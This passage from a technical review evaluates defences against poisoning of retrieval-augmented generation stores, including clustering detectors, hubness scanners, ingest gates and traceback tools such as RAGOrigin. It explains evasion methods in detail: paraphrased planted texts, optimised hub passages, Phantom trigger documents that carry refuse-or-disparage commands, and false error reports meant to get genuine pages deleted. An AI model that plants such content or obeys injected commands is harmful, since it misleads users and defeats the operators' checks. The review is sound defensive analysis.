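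FPR ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2) + e^λ(k − 1)λ + C(N, k)·p^k + O(p²)

where k is the number of neighbours, N is the number of other documents in the store, λ is p times the number of planted documents, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from N. The first part covers stray links among a harmless document's neighbours, and the second covers its links to planted documents. The combinatorial term, C(N, k)·p^k, covers the case in which at least k documents happen to be very similar to it. O(p²) stands for the remaining terms.

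A bound on an error rate is uninformative if it is above 1. On Natural Questions with ten neighbours, C(N, k) is about 5 × 10^57, so the combinatorial term is below 1 only if p is under about 1.7 in a million. If p were one in a million, the whole bound would be roughly 1%.

The paper does not report p for any of the stores. It notes that a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean makes p less than 0.01 if similarities follow a bell curve. In that case p would be 0.0062, and the combinatorial term would exceed 10^35. The true p is probably much smaller, because CleanBase computes its threshold from links between nearest neighbours, which are already unusually similar. But nobody has shown that p is small enough for the bound to be useful.

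One of the paper's experiments suggests that similarities between documents don't follow a bell curve. It tested a version without nearest neighbours, which linked any two documents whose similarity was more than six standard deviations above the average for random pairs. If similarities followed a bell curve, about 3,500 of the store's 3.6 trillion pairs would be above that threshold, but 2.34 billion were.

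The bound on the false negative rate has a similar weakness. With five planted documents per question, a step in its proof is valid on Natural Questions only if p is below about 2.6 in a million, and the theorem doesn't state this condition. When p is one in a million, the bound is still 44%, even if every pair of planted documents passes the threshold. The measured false negative rate for black-box PoisonedRAG was 9.6%.

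Both proofs also treat similarities as independent. In a real store, two documents that closely resemble a third usually resemble each other, so groups of three are much more common than independence would imply. The proofs also apply to a stricter rule, under which each document must be among the other's ten nearest neighbours. In the researchers' tests, that rule missed 13.4% of the planted documents on average, compared with 6.6% for the version they recommend. The measured error rates are therefore better evidence of CleanBase's accuracy than the bounds.

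### Making planted documents less alike

An attacker who knows about CleanBase can vary the planted texts. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword the PoisonedRAG texts for each question so that they differed from one another as much as possible while keeping their meaning. On Natural Questions, the share of planted texts that CleanBase missed rose from 9.6% to 41.4%, and the attack succeeded 52% of the time despite the clean-up.

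Much of the similarity may come from the target question at the start of every black-box text. Kumar and Sahaym removed only this question from the published texts. The retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions, but a simple filter for near-copies missed 98.9%, up from 67.8%. TrustRAG's clustering stage was affected much less, missing 7% instead of none. The study was small (40 test questions and a store of 24,295 documents) and did not test CleanBase.

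A stronger attacker knows the embedding model and can optimise each text to be close to the question but far from the other planted texts. Against this attack, CleanBase missed 96.1% of the planted documents on average. The attack succeeded 37.3% of the time with CleanBase and 38.7% without it, so the clean-up had almost no effect. Jin and colleagues stress that evading detection makes the attack less successful, since the ordinary white-box attack succeeded 48.8% of the time in the same test. That reduction is real, but modest for an attack that avoids detection almost completely.

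### Why a single planted document escapes

The simplest way to evade CleanBase is to plant fewer documents. CleanBase needs at least three similar documents to form a group, so one or two planted documents per question normally pass. Flagging pairs as well would catch two planted documents, but it would also flag the lamp shop's two policies. No group size helps against a single planted document, because CleanBase detects planted documents by their resemblance to each other.

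CleanBase can flag a lone planted document only if the document happens to closely resemble two genuine ones that also resemble each other. Deleting the group would then remove the genuine documents too. An attacker might exploit this by planting two close imitations of the current returns policy, so that CleanBase deletes the real page along with them. The researchers did not test this attack, but the risk of it is another reason to check flagged documents before deleting them.

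Jin and colleagues argue that planting fewer documents weakens the attack. In their test on FiQA, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 42% with five texts per question to 29% with two, and CleanBase did not reduce it further. But PoisonedRAG was not designed to work with so few texts. *DenialRAG* (2026) cites several earlier demonstrations that one planted document can be enough. Jin and colleagues did not test AuthChain or ToxicRAG, two attacks designed to work with a single text.

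## Adversarial Hubness Detector: counting how often each document is retrieved

CleanBase misses a planted document that resembles no other document in the store. Counting retrievals can still expose it if it is a hub, meaning that the retriever returns it for many unrelated questions. However, some hubs are ordinary documents that no attacker planted.

### Why some documents become hubs

If embeddings had only two or three dimensions, a question's nearest documents would simply be the ones in its neighbourhood. With several hundred dimensions, most documents are at nearly the same distance from a question, so a slight advantage decides which ones the retriever returns. A document near the centre of all the questions has that advantage for many of them at once. If all embeddings have length 1, the average similarity of a document x to the questions q₁ to qₙ is

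(1/n) Σ qᵢ · x = c · x

where c, the centroid, is the average of the question embeddings. Genuine documents that happen to point in nearly the same direction as c become natural hubs.

An attacker can deliberately create a hub, an item that is retrieved for unusually many queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), using a system that finds images to match a text caption. They averaged the embeddings of 100 captions, then slightly altered the pixels of an arbitrary image until its embedding was close to that average. In a collection of 5,000 images, the altered image ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102.

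This attack benefits from a gap between image and text embeddings. In ImageBind, one of the embedding models tested, an image and its correct caption have an average similarity of only 0.311. The altered images averaged 0.392 with captions in general, so they often ranked above the correct image. These hubs were less effective when the query was also an image. In a collection of 200 photographs, they ranked first for only 5.5% of the queries, though they reached the top ten for 87.7%.

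### GASLITEing and Phantom

Making a hub out of text is harder, because the attacker has to find words whose embedding lies near the target. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) added 100 tokens to a fixed message, then swapped those tokens to bring the passage's embedding closer to the average embedding of some sample questions. They tested nine retrievers on a store of 8.8 million MS-MARCO passages.

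| Target | Passages planted | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| New questions about one concept | 10 | More than half, on six of the nine retrievers |
| New questions on any subject | 1 | 0% |
| New questions on any subject | 100 | 5–20% on most retrievers |

No single passage dominated this store nearly as much as the altered image dominated its collection. An attack aimed at one concept is more practical. In a simulated product search, ten passages about an invented phone brand reached the top ten results for 76.2% of new questions about buying a phone. Passages about the iPhone did so for 75.0%, although there were over 10,000 times as many of them.

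GASLITEing passages can also still work after being split into chunks. Ben-Tov and Sharif hid ten of them in the Harry Potter books and loaded the books into OpenWebUI, a chat application. A planted passage reached the top three results for 65% of 20 questions about the main character, and 35% of the answers became negative about him. A perplexity check can catch the basic version of the attack, but passages with only ten added tokens, or with more natural wording, evaded it and kept most of their effectiveness.

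*Phantom* aims at questions that contain a particular word, such as a brand name. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, take ordinary questions q₁ to qₙ, add the trigger word to each, and adjust the planted text p to minimise

L = (1/n) Σ [ sim(p, qⱼ) − sim(p, qⱼ + trigger) ]

The text thus becomes similar to questions with the trigger and dissimilar to the same questions without it. In the main tests, with six triggers, the retriever failed to return the document for at most 10.7% of questions containing the trigger.

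The document also carries a command, such as to refuse an answer or disparage the brand. Four small open-weight models complied in 67% to 100% of cases, although some often refused to answer even without an attack. GPT-4 followed the command to refuse in only 11% to 25% of cases. The attack also worked on NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, even though the team did not know its retriever.

A Phantom document is a hub only among questions about its trigger. If one question in 1,000 mentions the trigger, the document gets about ten hits in a sample of 10,000 questions. Whether that looks suspicious depends on how many hits ordinary documents get.

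### How the scanner scores a document

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes Cisco's open-source scanner, which runs sampled queries to estimate how often each document is retrieved. The tests used 10,000 queries per scan. Half were the embeddings of random documents and half were the centres of document clusters, so that the sample covered all subjects. The scanner can also use real questions if the operator has them.

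For each query, the scanner retrieves the top 20 documents and credits each with a weighted hit:

hᵢ = Σ w_rank(r) · w_dist(d)

The sum covers all queries that return document i, where r is the document's rank and d is its distance from the query. Hits near the top or at a short distance count for more, but the paper does not specify the two weighting functions. Dividing the sum by the number of queries gives a rate.

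The scanner then measures how far each document is from the median. In the usual form of this score,

zᵢ = (hᵢ − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of all the distances from the median. Suppose five documents have 36, 38, 40, 42 and 4,000 hits. The last one raises the mean to 831 and is only 2 standard deviations above it. But the median is 40 and the MAD is 2, so its robust score is over 1,300. A hub can hide itself by inflating the average, but it barely moves the median.

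Next, the scanner sorts the queries into C topics and uses entropy to measure how widely a document's hits are spread:

Eᵢ = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C

Here p_c is the share of the document's hits that come from topic c. The result is 0 if all hits come from one topic and 1 if they come equally from all topics. Hubs aimed at all topics scored 0.92 in the tests, and those aimed at one topic scored 0.06.

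For the 200 most suspicious documents, the stability check adds random noise to the query embeddings and repeats the search. It then divides each document's average number of hits with noise by its original number. A ratio near 1 counts as suspicious, because a central hub should keep its hits when the queries move slightly.

The reported test of this check is puzzling because, under Habler and colleagues' own formula, losing hits lowers a document's ratio and makes it less suspicious. Yet when the noise was added, some hubs made by averaging document embeddings lost up to 68% of their hits, and they present this as evidence that the check catches such hubs. The noise was also 15 times the default setting. In a 512-dimensional embedding, it adds a vector about 3.4 times as long as the query, so the altered queries would have borne little resemblance to the originals.

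Finally, the scanner adds the scores, with default weights of 1.0 for the hit score, 0.3 for spread and 0.2 for stability. Two optional scores, each with a weight of 0.5, cover hubs within one topic and hubs that cross between media, such as text and images. By default, the scanner labels the top 1% of documents high risk, so it would give 10,000 documents that label even in a clean store of a million.

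### When the median is zero

The robust score fails in a large store. Suppose a defender runs 10,000 queries on a million documents and retrieves ten results for each. Those 100,000 hits leave at least 900,000 documents with none, so the median hit count is zero. Since most documents are exactly at the median, the MAD is also zero, and the formula divides by zero.

The scanner's own setting of 20 results per query doubles the average to 0.2 hits per document, but at least 800,000 documents still have no hits. The median rises above zero only when more than half the documents have a hit, which takes over 25,000 queries even if no document is returned twice. In practice it takes many more, because hubs collect a large share of the hits.

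Habler and colleagues do not explain what the scanner does when the denominator is zero. They report ordinary finite scores for a million passages, so the software must substitute some other value. One option is to set a minimum for the denominator. A later paper, *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), does this in its topic-by-topic score, where the minimum is the rate that corresponds to a single hit. Under that rule, when the median is zero, a document's score equals its number of hits, so a Phantom document with ten hits would score 10.

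The choice of substitute can change every score in the store, so a defender with a large store should check that choice before relying on a fixed threshold.

### Results on 5,000 and on a million documents

The main tests used three stores of about 5,000 items each: food photographs from Food-101, general photographs from MS-COCO, and financial texts from FiQA. Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each image store and five in FiQA. They measured detection within an alert budget, the share of the store that staff are prepared to check.

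| Store | Alert budget | Items to check | Hubs found | Harmless items among the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 and MS-COCO | 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| Food-101 and MS-COCO | 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| FiQA | 0.1% | 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The scanner found 90% of the image hubs at a 0.2% budget and 100% at 0.4%. Counting hits accounted for most of the detections. On Food-101, hit counting alone found 80% of the hubs at the smaller budget, and adding the spread score raised this to 100%. The full set of checks found 90%, one hub fewer, so the other checks did not help on this dataset.

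These hubs were easier to detect than planted texts would be, because the researchers optimised embeddings directly and never had to find an image or text that produced them. They also made the hubs without using any knowledge of the scanner. In a separate test, detection became less reliable when hubs made up a larger share of the store. For a collection of computer code, the AUC fell from 1.00 when up to 2% of items were planted to 0.76 when 10% were.

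To measure false alarms on a larger scale, the team scanned a million genuine MS MARCO passages. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and no passage reached 10. The planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17, so the team suggests investigating any document that scores above 10.

But they planted no hubs among the million passages, so the audit shows how many alerts an operator should expect, but not that the scanner would find a hub in a store of that size. The scores of 13 to 17 come from stores where each item received about 40 hits on average, while the clean scores come from a store where the average was about 0.2. The median there must have been zero, so a score of 10 may mean something quite different. A 0.2% budget would also mean checking 2,000 passages.

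### Checking each document before it enters the store

A periodic scan leaves new documents unchecked until the next scan. If the lamp shop scans every Sunday, a page planted on Monday can affect answers for six days. Pathak and Sharma avoid this delay by testing each document before the retriever can return it.

Their gate keeps a fixed set of M sample questions, called sentinels. For each sentinel qⱼ it stores a threshold τⱼ, the similarity of the tenth-closest document now in the store. A new document d would enter that question's top ten if its similarity exceeded τⱼ. Its hub score is the share of sentinels for which this happens:

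h(d) = (1/M) Σ 1[ d · qⱼ > τⱼ ]

The gate holds a document for review if its score reaches a limit θ. The researchers set θ so that about 1% of a separate sample of ordinary documents would exceed it. For a store of 100,000 documents, θ was 0.0007, or about four of the 5,571 sentinels.

Scoring a document and updating the thresholds took 0.9 milliseconds, about 3% of the time needed to add the document to the store. The gate keeps a short list of the closest similarities for every sentinel, so it doesn't have to rescan the store for each new document. Pathak and Sharma still recommend a periodic scan for questions that the sentinels don't cover. Deletions are another reason to scan, since removing genuine documents can let an admitted document rise into more top-ten lists.

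The gate caught every hub aimed at all subjects. When hubs were built from actual tokens instead of by optimising embeddings directly, it caught an average of 91% over five runs and 79% in the worst run.

### Does it help to scan each topic separately?

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that lowers the scores of images that are too similar to a bank of typical queries. The defence stopped their general hub from ranking first for any caption. But hubs aimed at one group of related captions still ranked first for 95.3% of their targets, because those captions made up only a small part of the bank.

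Topic-by-topic scanning appeared to work in a test by Habler and colleagues. They planted ten hubs aimed at one topic and added 15 harmless hubs that the retriever returned for all kinds of queries. Limited to ten alerts, a scan restricted to queries on the target topic found all ten planted hubs, while a scan of the whole store found none of them.

Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from their topic-by-topic gate. On two stores and with five embedding models, it caught no more of the directly optimised hubs than the general gate did. In five repeated runs with one of the models, it caught 2 percentage points more on average, but no more in three of the runs. It caught 85% of the hubs made from tokens, while the general gate caught 91%.

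The two studies measured different things:

| | Habler and colleagues | Pathak and Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless hubs | 15 added for the test | Those already in the store |
| Documents to check | The ten with the highest scores | All above a fixed limit |
| Topic hubs found by the general check | 0% | 100% at the main setting |
| Topic hubs found by the topic check | 100% | 100% at the main setting |

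In the first study, the 15 harmless hubs filled all ten places on the list. The planted hubs still scored high, and the general scan's AUC was 0.995. In a store of about 5,000 items, that puts an average of about 25 harmless items above each planted hub, so a somewhat longer list would probably have included most of the planted hubs. The topic scan was also given the right topic. A defender who had to scan 40 topics with ten alerts each would have 400 items to check.

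In the second study, the gate held every document above the limit, so harmless hubs could not crowd out planted ones. At the main setting, it caught all the topic hubs, so a topic check could not have caught any more. When Pathak and Sharma ran Cisco's scanner on the same data, it also found all the hubs in both modes.

They attribute this result to anisotropy, the tendency of text embeddings to crowd into a narrow range of directions. The centre of one topic then points in much the same direction as the centre of all questions, so a text that moves toward the topic also becomes more similar to everything else. When they forced hubs to avoid other topics, the hubs were also retrieved for fewer questions on their own topic. One hub that reached 59% of its target questions was still in the top ten for 6.6% of all questions, while another that was almost never retrieved for other topics reached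 only 7% of its targets.

A group of COVID-19 papers with only 50 questions was an exception. A hub there could affect its own topic but have little effect elsewhere, and it escaped both gates. The topic version did worse because many genuine papers in this narrow field were also hub-like. Topic scans are thus most useful when other hubs fill a short alert list, but they may work worst on small, isolated topics, where they seem most needed.

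### Simulated questions and real retrieval logs

How often a document is retrieved depends on the queries used in the test. Cisco's tests took their queries from the stored items, which requires no user data and so works before the system has any users. But these queries reflect the contents of the store, which may differ from what customers ask about. If half the lamp shop's documents are technical data sheets, about half the random queries will resemble data sheets, even if most customers ask about returns.

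Pathak and Sharma checked how closely retrieval counts from their sentinels, mostly real questions from public test collections, matched counts from the full set of questions. With about half the questions, the two rankings of documents had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical order. The correlation rose to 0.92 with 8,000 sentinels and 0.98 with all the questions. Strong hubs can therefore be found with a sample, but documents with only a few hits may still be ranked wrongly.

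If a retrieval log stores each user question, its time, and the returned documents with their ranks, a defender can count hits per document without running new searches. These counts also weight each question by how often users ask it, and the log would show a new page that is suddenly returned for questions on many subjects. None of these studies tested a scanner on the logs of a working system, so scanners' accuracy on such data is unknown.

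Logs record a document only after the retriever has returned it to someone, so they cannot prevent users from being exposed to a planted document before it is detected. Demand also changes for legitimate reasons, such as more customers asking about the returns policy in January. A defender could use past questions from the logs as sentinel queries to test new documents before admitting them, add simulated questions for subjects that nobody has asked about yet, and use later logs to check the documents that were admitted.

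### Rare questions and popular glossaries

Suppose an attacker plants a page targeting a question that accounts for one in 100,000 questions the lamp shop receives. A random sample of 10,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of including it. Even if it does, the page gets one hit, like thousands of ordinary pages. PoisonedRAG texts also target single questions, and the retriever rarely returns them for others. Pathak and Sharma exclude single-question attacks from their study, and Habler and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner may miss attacks with few hits.

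The shop's glossary has the opposite problem. It explains terms from every part of the business, so the retriever may return it for all kinds of questions. The hits in this example are invented.

| Document | Returns | Delivery | Lighting | Repairs | Total | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Returns policy | 57 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0.14 |
| Page planted for one rare question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

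The harmless glossary has the most hits and the widest spread, and the planted page has the lowest values in both columns. Lowering the threshold would flag the returns policy long before the planted page.

Pathak and Sharma tested 1,500 definitions and overviews, and their gate held back only 1.1% of them, about the same share as for random documents. But it held back 86% of the natural hubs, the 1% of documents that the retriever returned most often. These hubs would account for most of the false alarms in the store. A false positive rate of about 1% therefore understates the harm of automatic deletion, which would remove many of the documents that users' questions retrieve most often.

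A hit count cannot show whether a frequently retrieved document is harmful. Scoring documents by the results of using them would require a record of those results. Chang, Habler and Narajala, who announced the scanner on Cisco's blog, recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content. Such a scan could reveal the command in a Phantom document, but not a false returns period.

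## RAGForensics and RAGOrigin: tracing a wrong answer to its documents

A defender who missed a planted page can still find it once a customer reports the false answer. The report includes the question the attacker chose and the answer the page produced, so the defender can start from those instead of searching the whole store.

In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which they describe as the first system for tracing a wrong answer to the documents that caused it. The defender needs access to all the stored documents and the ability to run the retriever and a language model, but doesn't need the parameters of either, so the method also works with commercial models.

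### RAGForensics: judge, remove and retrieve again

RAGForensics first retrieves the k documents most similar to the reported question. A language model then reads each document separately, along with the question and the wrong answer, and judges whether the document is meant to lead a model to that answer. Its instructions are to use no other knowledge and to ignore whether the answer is correct. RAGForensics removes the documents that the language model flags and retrieves again from the rest. It stops when the language model has cleared k documents.

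Suppose an attacker plants five pages in the lamp shop's store, all giving customers 7 days to return a lamp, and the system retrieves three documents at a time. The first search returns three planted pages, which the defender removes. The second returns the 2023 policy and the other two planted pages. The defender removes the planted pages, but the judge clears the policy because "60 days" does not support "7 days". The third search returns the 2023 policy, the current policy and the page about cleaning lampshades. The judge clears all three, so the defender stops searching. If the defender had stopped after the first search, the two remaining planted pages would have replaced the first three in the results.

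The researchers tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO against three attacks: both versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants explicit commands. They planted five texts per question and gathered 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset. GPT-4o-mini served as both generator and judge. RAGForensics missed between 0% and 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 2.7% of the harmless ones.

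An alternative that takes less computation is to prompt the generator to list the documents it used. This caught nearly all the planted commands but missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts. The list is therefore a useful first clue to the source of a wrong answer, but it may omit some of the responsible documents.

After the clean-up, no attack succeeded on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO, but success rates on HotpotQA were still between 6% and 12%. The highest rate was for white-box PoisonedRAG, where RAGForensics missed only about eight of 250 planted texts but the system still gave the target answer to six of the 50 questions.

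Removing a false answer doesn't necessarily produce a correct one. After the clean-up, the system correctly answered 52% to 56% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 40% to 54% from HotpotQA and 80% to 84% from MS-MARCO. For the rest, it usually gave another wrong answer or none.

To repair these answers, Zhang and colleagues add a short correct text to the store, wrapped in a marker that signals the generator to rely on it over the other documents. Accuracy on the reported questions rose to between 96% and 100%, as expected when someone has supplied the answer to each question. An attacker who learned the marker could also put it on a planted page.

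### RAGOrigin: three scores for each document

Largely the same team later designed RAGOrigin, which replaces the judge's verdict with a numerical score (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*). The method first sets how many documents to examine. It sorts the documents by their similarity to the question and divides them into groups of k. The generator answers the question from each group in turn, and another model checks each answer against the reported wrong one. The search stops when exactly half of the groups tried so far have reproduced the wrong answer. For example, if the first group reproduces it and the second does not, RAGOrigin examines only those two groups. The search usually covers a few dozen documents at most.

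Each document u in these groups then gets three scores. Let q be the question and r the reported wrong answer, with |q| and |r| tokens respectively:

ES(u) = sim(E(q), E(u))

SC(u) = (1/|q|) Σ log P(qⱼ | u, q₁ … qⱼ₋₁)

GC(u) = (1/|r|) Σ log P(rⱼ | u, q, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁)

ES is the retriever's similarity score, where E turns a text into its embedding. SC measures how well a language model predicts the words of the question given the document. GC measures how well it predicts the wrong answer given the document and the question. SC and GC are average log probabilities, so they are negative, and a value closer to zero means a better prediction. A small open-weight model computes them because commercial generators often don't provide their probabilities.

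The three scores have different scales. RAGOrigin therefore subtracts the mean of each score over the examined documents, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the results:

RS(u) = [ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)] / 3

where the prime marks a standardised score. K-means, the clustering method that TrustRAG also uses, then splits the documents into two groups by their responsibility score RS. RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher average, so nobody has to set a threshold in advance.

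Suppose a customer reports that the lamp shop's system gave a return period of 7 days. The knowledge store holds two planted pages, A1 and A2, and k is 3. The first group contains A1, A2 and the 2023 policy, and the generator again answers "7 days". It answers "30 days" from the second group. Half of the groups have now reproduced the error, so RAGOrigin scores the six documents in these two groups. The three underlying scores are invented.

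| Document | ES | SC | GC | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: planted, 7 days | 0.91 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 1.23 |
| A2: planted, 7 days | 0.90 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 1.12 |
| B: policy of 2023, 60 days | 0.86 | −1.9 | −3.0 | −0.15 |
| C: current policy, 30 days | 0.84 | −2.0 | −3.1 | −0.27 |
| D: cleaning a lampshade | 0.58 | −2.4 | −2.5 | −0.83 |
| E: delivery times | 0.47 | −2.6 | −2.3 | −1.10 |

A1's standardised scores are 0.88, 1.38 and 1.42, which average 1.23. K-means puts A1 and A2 in one group, with an average of 1.18, and the other four in another, with an average of −0.59. The cut-off is midway between these averages, at about 0.29. The two genuine policies are almost as similar to the question as the planted pages, but they make "7 days" a less likely answer.

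If the customer had reported "60 days" instead, the 2023 policy would have had the highest GC score. Both methods look for documents that support the reported answer, so in principle they can also find an outdated page that nobody planted. The experiments tested detection only on planted texts, so the error rates may not apply to old policies.

### Tests on refusals and other attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against nine attacks on five question collections. They planted five texts per question and used 100 wrong answers for each combination of attack and collection. RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the harmless documents it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. After the flagged documents were removed, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time.

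They also ran RAGForensics on the same attacks. The table shows the results for six of them on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Planted texts missed by RAGForensics | Attack success after its clean-up | Planted texts missed by RAGOrigin | Attack success after its clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
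| BadRAG | 79% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

The last four attacks use different methods to get a text retrieved, but in this test they all had the same target answer, a statement that the system could not provide false or misleading information. The researchers attribute RAGForensics's poor results to sophisticated commands that mislead the judge. A simpler reason may be that the judge doesn't recognise a refusal as a harmful answer. In one published example, the planted text contained an instruction to reply only with the refusal. The judge concluded that the text merely repeated the question and that the answer was a standard disclaimer. The four results may therefore reflect one weakness, which a better instruction to the judge might partly correct.

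RAGOrigin avoids this problem because it measures how much a document raises the probability of the reported words, without interpreting their meaning.

The tests of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin don't include CorruptRAG, AuthChain or ToxicRAG, attacks that can succeed with one planted text. The closest experiment used target answers that present the old fact as once true but since changed, much as CorruptRAG does. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of the texts planted in that experiment.

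Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks that exploit how RAGOrigin works. They added harmless text to the planted documents, combined texts written for different questions, and added strings that lower the SC and GC scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still missed almost none of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the harmless ones.

Another attack splits the falsehood between two documents, neither of which produces the wrong answer alone. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of these documents, even though scoring each document separately should make this attack difficult to trace. The copied question at the start of both documents probably kept their other two scores high. CamoDocs, which leaves out the question, would be a harder test.

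### How many documents a report costs

The false positive rates of about 3% do much less harm here than in a search of the whole store, such as CleanBase's. RAGOrigin's results suggest that it examined only six or seven harmless documents for each report of a black-box PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions. At 3%, it would wrongly flag about one document for every five reports, so staff could easily check all of them.

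RAGOrigin took between 1.3 and 2.2 seconds per report on a machine with eight NVIDIA A800 processors, only slightly longer than an ordinary answer takes. GPT-4o-mini charges were at most $0.0004. According to Zhang and colleagues, RAGForensics has similar running times and costs. These figures exclude staff time spent reading reports, which will usually be the larger expense.

Searching beyond the top k is essential to this accuracy. A version of RAGOrigin that scored only the top five documents missed 48% of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions. Most likely, all five documents were planted, and K-means, which has to form two groups, put about half in the harmless group.

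### RAGCharacter: finding the responsible sentence

A document that causes a wrong answer can be mostly accurate. An insider might change one number in the lamp shop's long returns policy and leave the address, opening hours and rules for damaged goods intact. Deleting the document would remove that correct information too. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) therefore try to locate the responsible text within a document. Their system, RAGCharacter, needs a log of each answer with the full prompt and the position of every document in that prompt.

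After a report of a wrong answer, RAGCharacter first looks for the highest-ranked document that contains that answer. It masks the answer's words there and runs the generator again. If the error disappears, the search ends after one extra model call. Otherwise, RAGCharacter masks whole documents one at a time to find the one whose absence weakens the error most. It then repeats this test with sentences and shorter phrases inside that document. Finally, it cuts the phrase roughly in half up to six times, each time keeping a part whose removal still suppresses the error.

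For the insider's edit, this search might narrow from the returns policy to the sentence "Customers may return lamps within 7 days", and then to "7 days". Staff can then restore the correct number without changing the rest of the page.

RAGCharacter allows up to three rounds, each testing at most five documents, five sentences and 12 phrases before the final cuts. A hard case therefore takes a few dozen model calls, regardless of the size of the store. But RAGCharacter examines only documents in the original prompt, so it would miss a planted page ranked just below them until that page caused another reported error. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin would probably find the page while tracing the first error.

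Masking one document at a time also works poorly when several planted documents support the same false answer, because the others still lead the model to it. A related problem may have affected ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general tools that measure how much each part of a prompt contributes to an answer. They missed between 24% and 52% of the planted texts in the RAGOrigin tests on Natural Questions.

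Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter with five attacks and six language models on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. They mainly measured how accurately it located the planted words, and they left removal for the operator to decide later. They used the F1 score, where 1 means that the method marked exactly the right characters. Averaged over the models, the score was between 0.86 and 0.98 on Natural Questions and between 0.69 and 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. Up to 13% of the marked text was harmless on Natural Questions and up to 23% on MS-MARCO. Cui and Liu also adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to mark short passages, and these versions scored between 0.36 and 0.82 on Natural Questions.

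These scores are weaker evidence of how well masking works than they seem. RAGCharacter outputs two passages, one that masking shows to affect the answer and one that it reports as evidence. The evaluation uses the second. When the wrong answer's exact words appear in the document, RAGCharacter finds this passage by searching for them. The test also includes only wrong answers that match planted text in the prompt. With Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, 29% to 48% of the answers on MS-MARCO were excluded because they matched no planted answer. Those are probably the cases where a simple text search would fail and masking would be most useful.

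GPT-5-mini, the newest model in the test, gave a planted false answer to at most 10% of the questions, so there were far fewer such answers to trace. However, it declined to answer at least 88% of the questions.

### Errors that no document caused

A model can also give a wrong answer from memory or by misreading a correct document. Removing documents would not fix the first kind of error and would make the second worse.

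RAGForensics deals with this by running the question again after the clean-up. If the answer is still the same, it rules out planted documents as the cause of the error. But a planted document that the clean-up missed can also keep the answer the same. On HotpotQA, the attacks that survived the clean-up would have made the test attribute the error to the model in 6% to 12% of cases. An operator should keep the removed documents until the test is over, since some may need to be restored.

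Before tracing a wrong answer, RAGOrigin has the generator answer the question without documents. If it makes the same mistake, the fault probably lies in what it learned during training. Zhang and colleagues gathered 100 wrong answers from each collection without any attack, and the test correctly recognised 97% of them. An attacker could exploit the test by choosing a common misconception as the target answer, because the model might repeat it from memory and the planted page would then stay in the store.

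Neither test identifies a misreading reliably. Suppose the lamp shop's current policy allows 30 days for lamps and 7 days for light bulbs, and the generator confuses the two. Without documents, the generator probably wouldn't answer "7 days", so RAGOrigin would start tracing. K-means always produces a group with a higher average, so RAGOrigin would flag at least one document, probably the policy itself. RAGForensics can clear every document, but its judge might make the same mistake as the generator.

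RAGCharacter traces an error only if the wrong answer overlaps with text in a retrieved document. This excludes many errors that come from the model's memory, but the light bulb rule would pass the check because it contains "7 days".

All three methods also need a specific wrong answer to trace. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGForensics cannot trace attacks designed to cause random errors, because a random answer may have no clear connection to any planted text.

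### Unreported errors and false reports

The tests start with wrong answers that someone has already reported, but in practice a customer who reads that the return period is 7 days may keep the lamp without reporting the error. If one in 50 customers who receive the false answer reports it, an average of 50 will have seen it by the first report. The most harmful errors may also be the hardest to notice, because people usually ask about things they don't know.

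Users who report an error don't need to remember its exact wording, because RAGOrigin worked almost as well when the researchers paraphrased the reported answer. It also still worked when they added ten relevant documents per question to the store after the error, so a defender doesn't have to respond before the store changes.

A dishonest report is a more serious problem because it can cause good documents to be deleted. Suppose a competitor asks the lamp shop's system about returns, receives the correct answer of 30 days, and reports it as wrong. RAGForensics tells its judge to ignore whether the reported answer is correct, so the judge would flag the current policy for supporting "30 days". RAGOrigin would give the policy a high GC score for the same reason. If the system then deleted the policy automatically, it would base its next answer on the 2023 policy. A customer who mistakenly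 believes that the old policy still applies could do the same damage.

Anyone with access to a feedback button can file such a report, even without write access to the store. An attacker who also has write access could plant a false page and then report the true answer as wrong until the genuine page is removed, so the planted page no longer has to compete with it.

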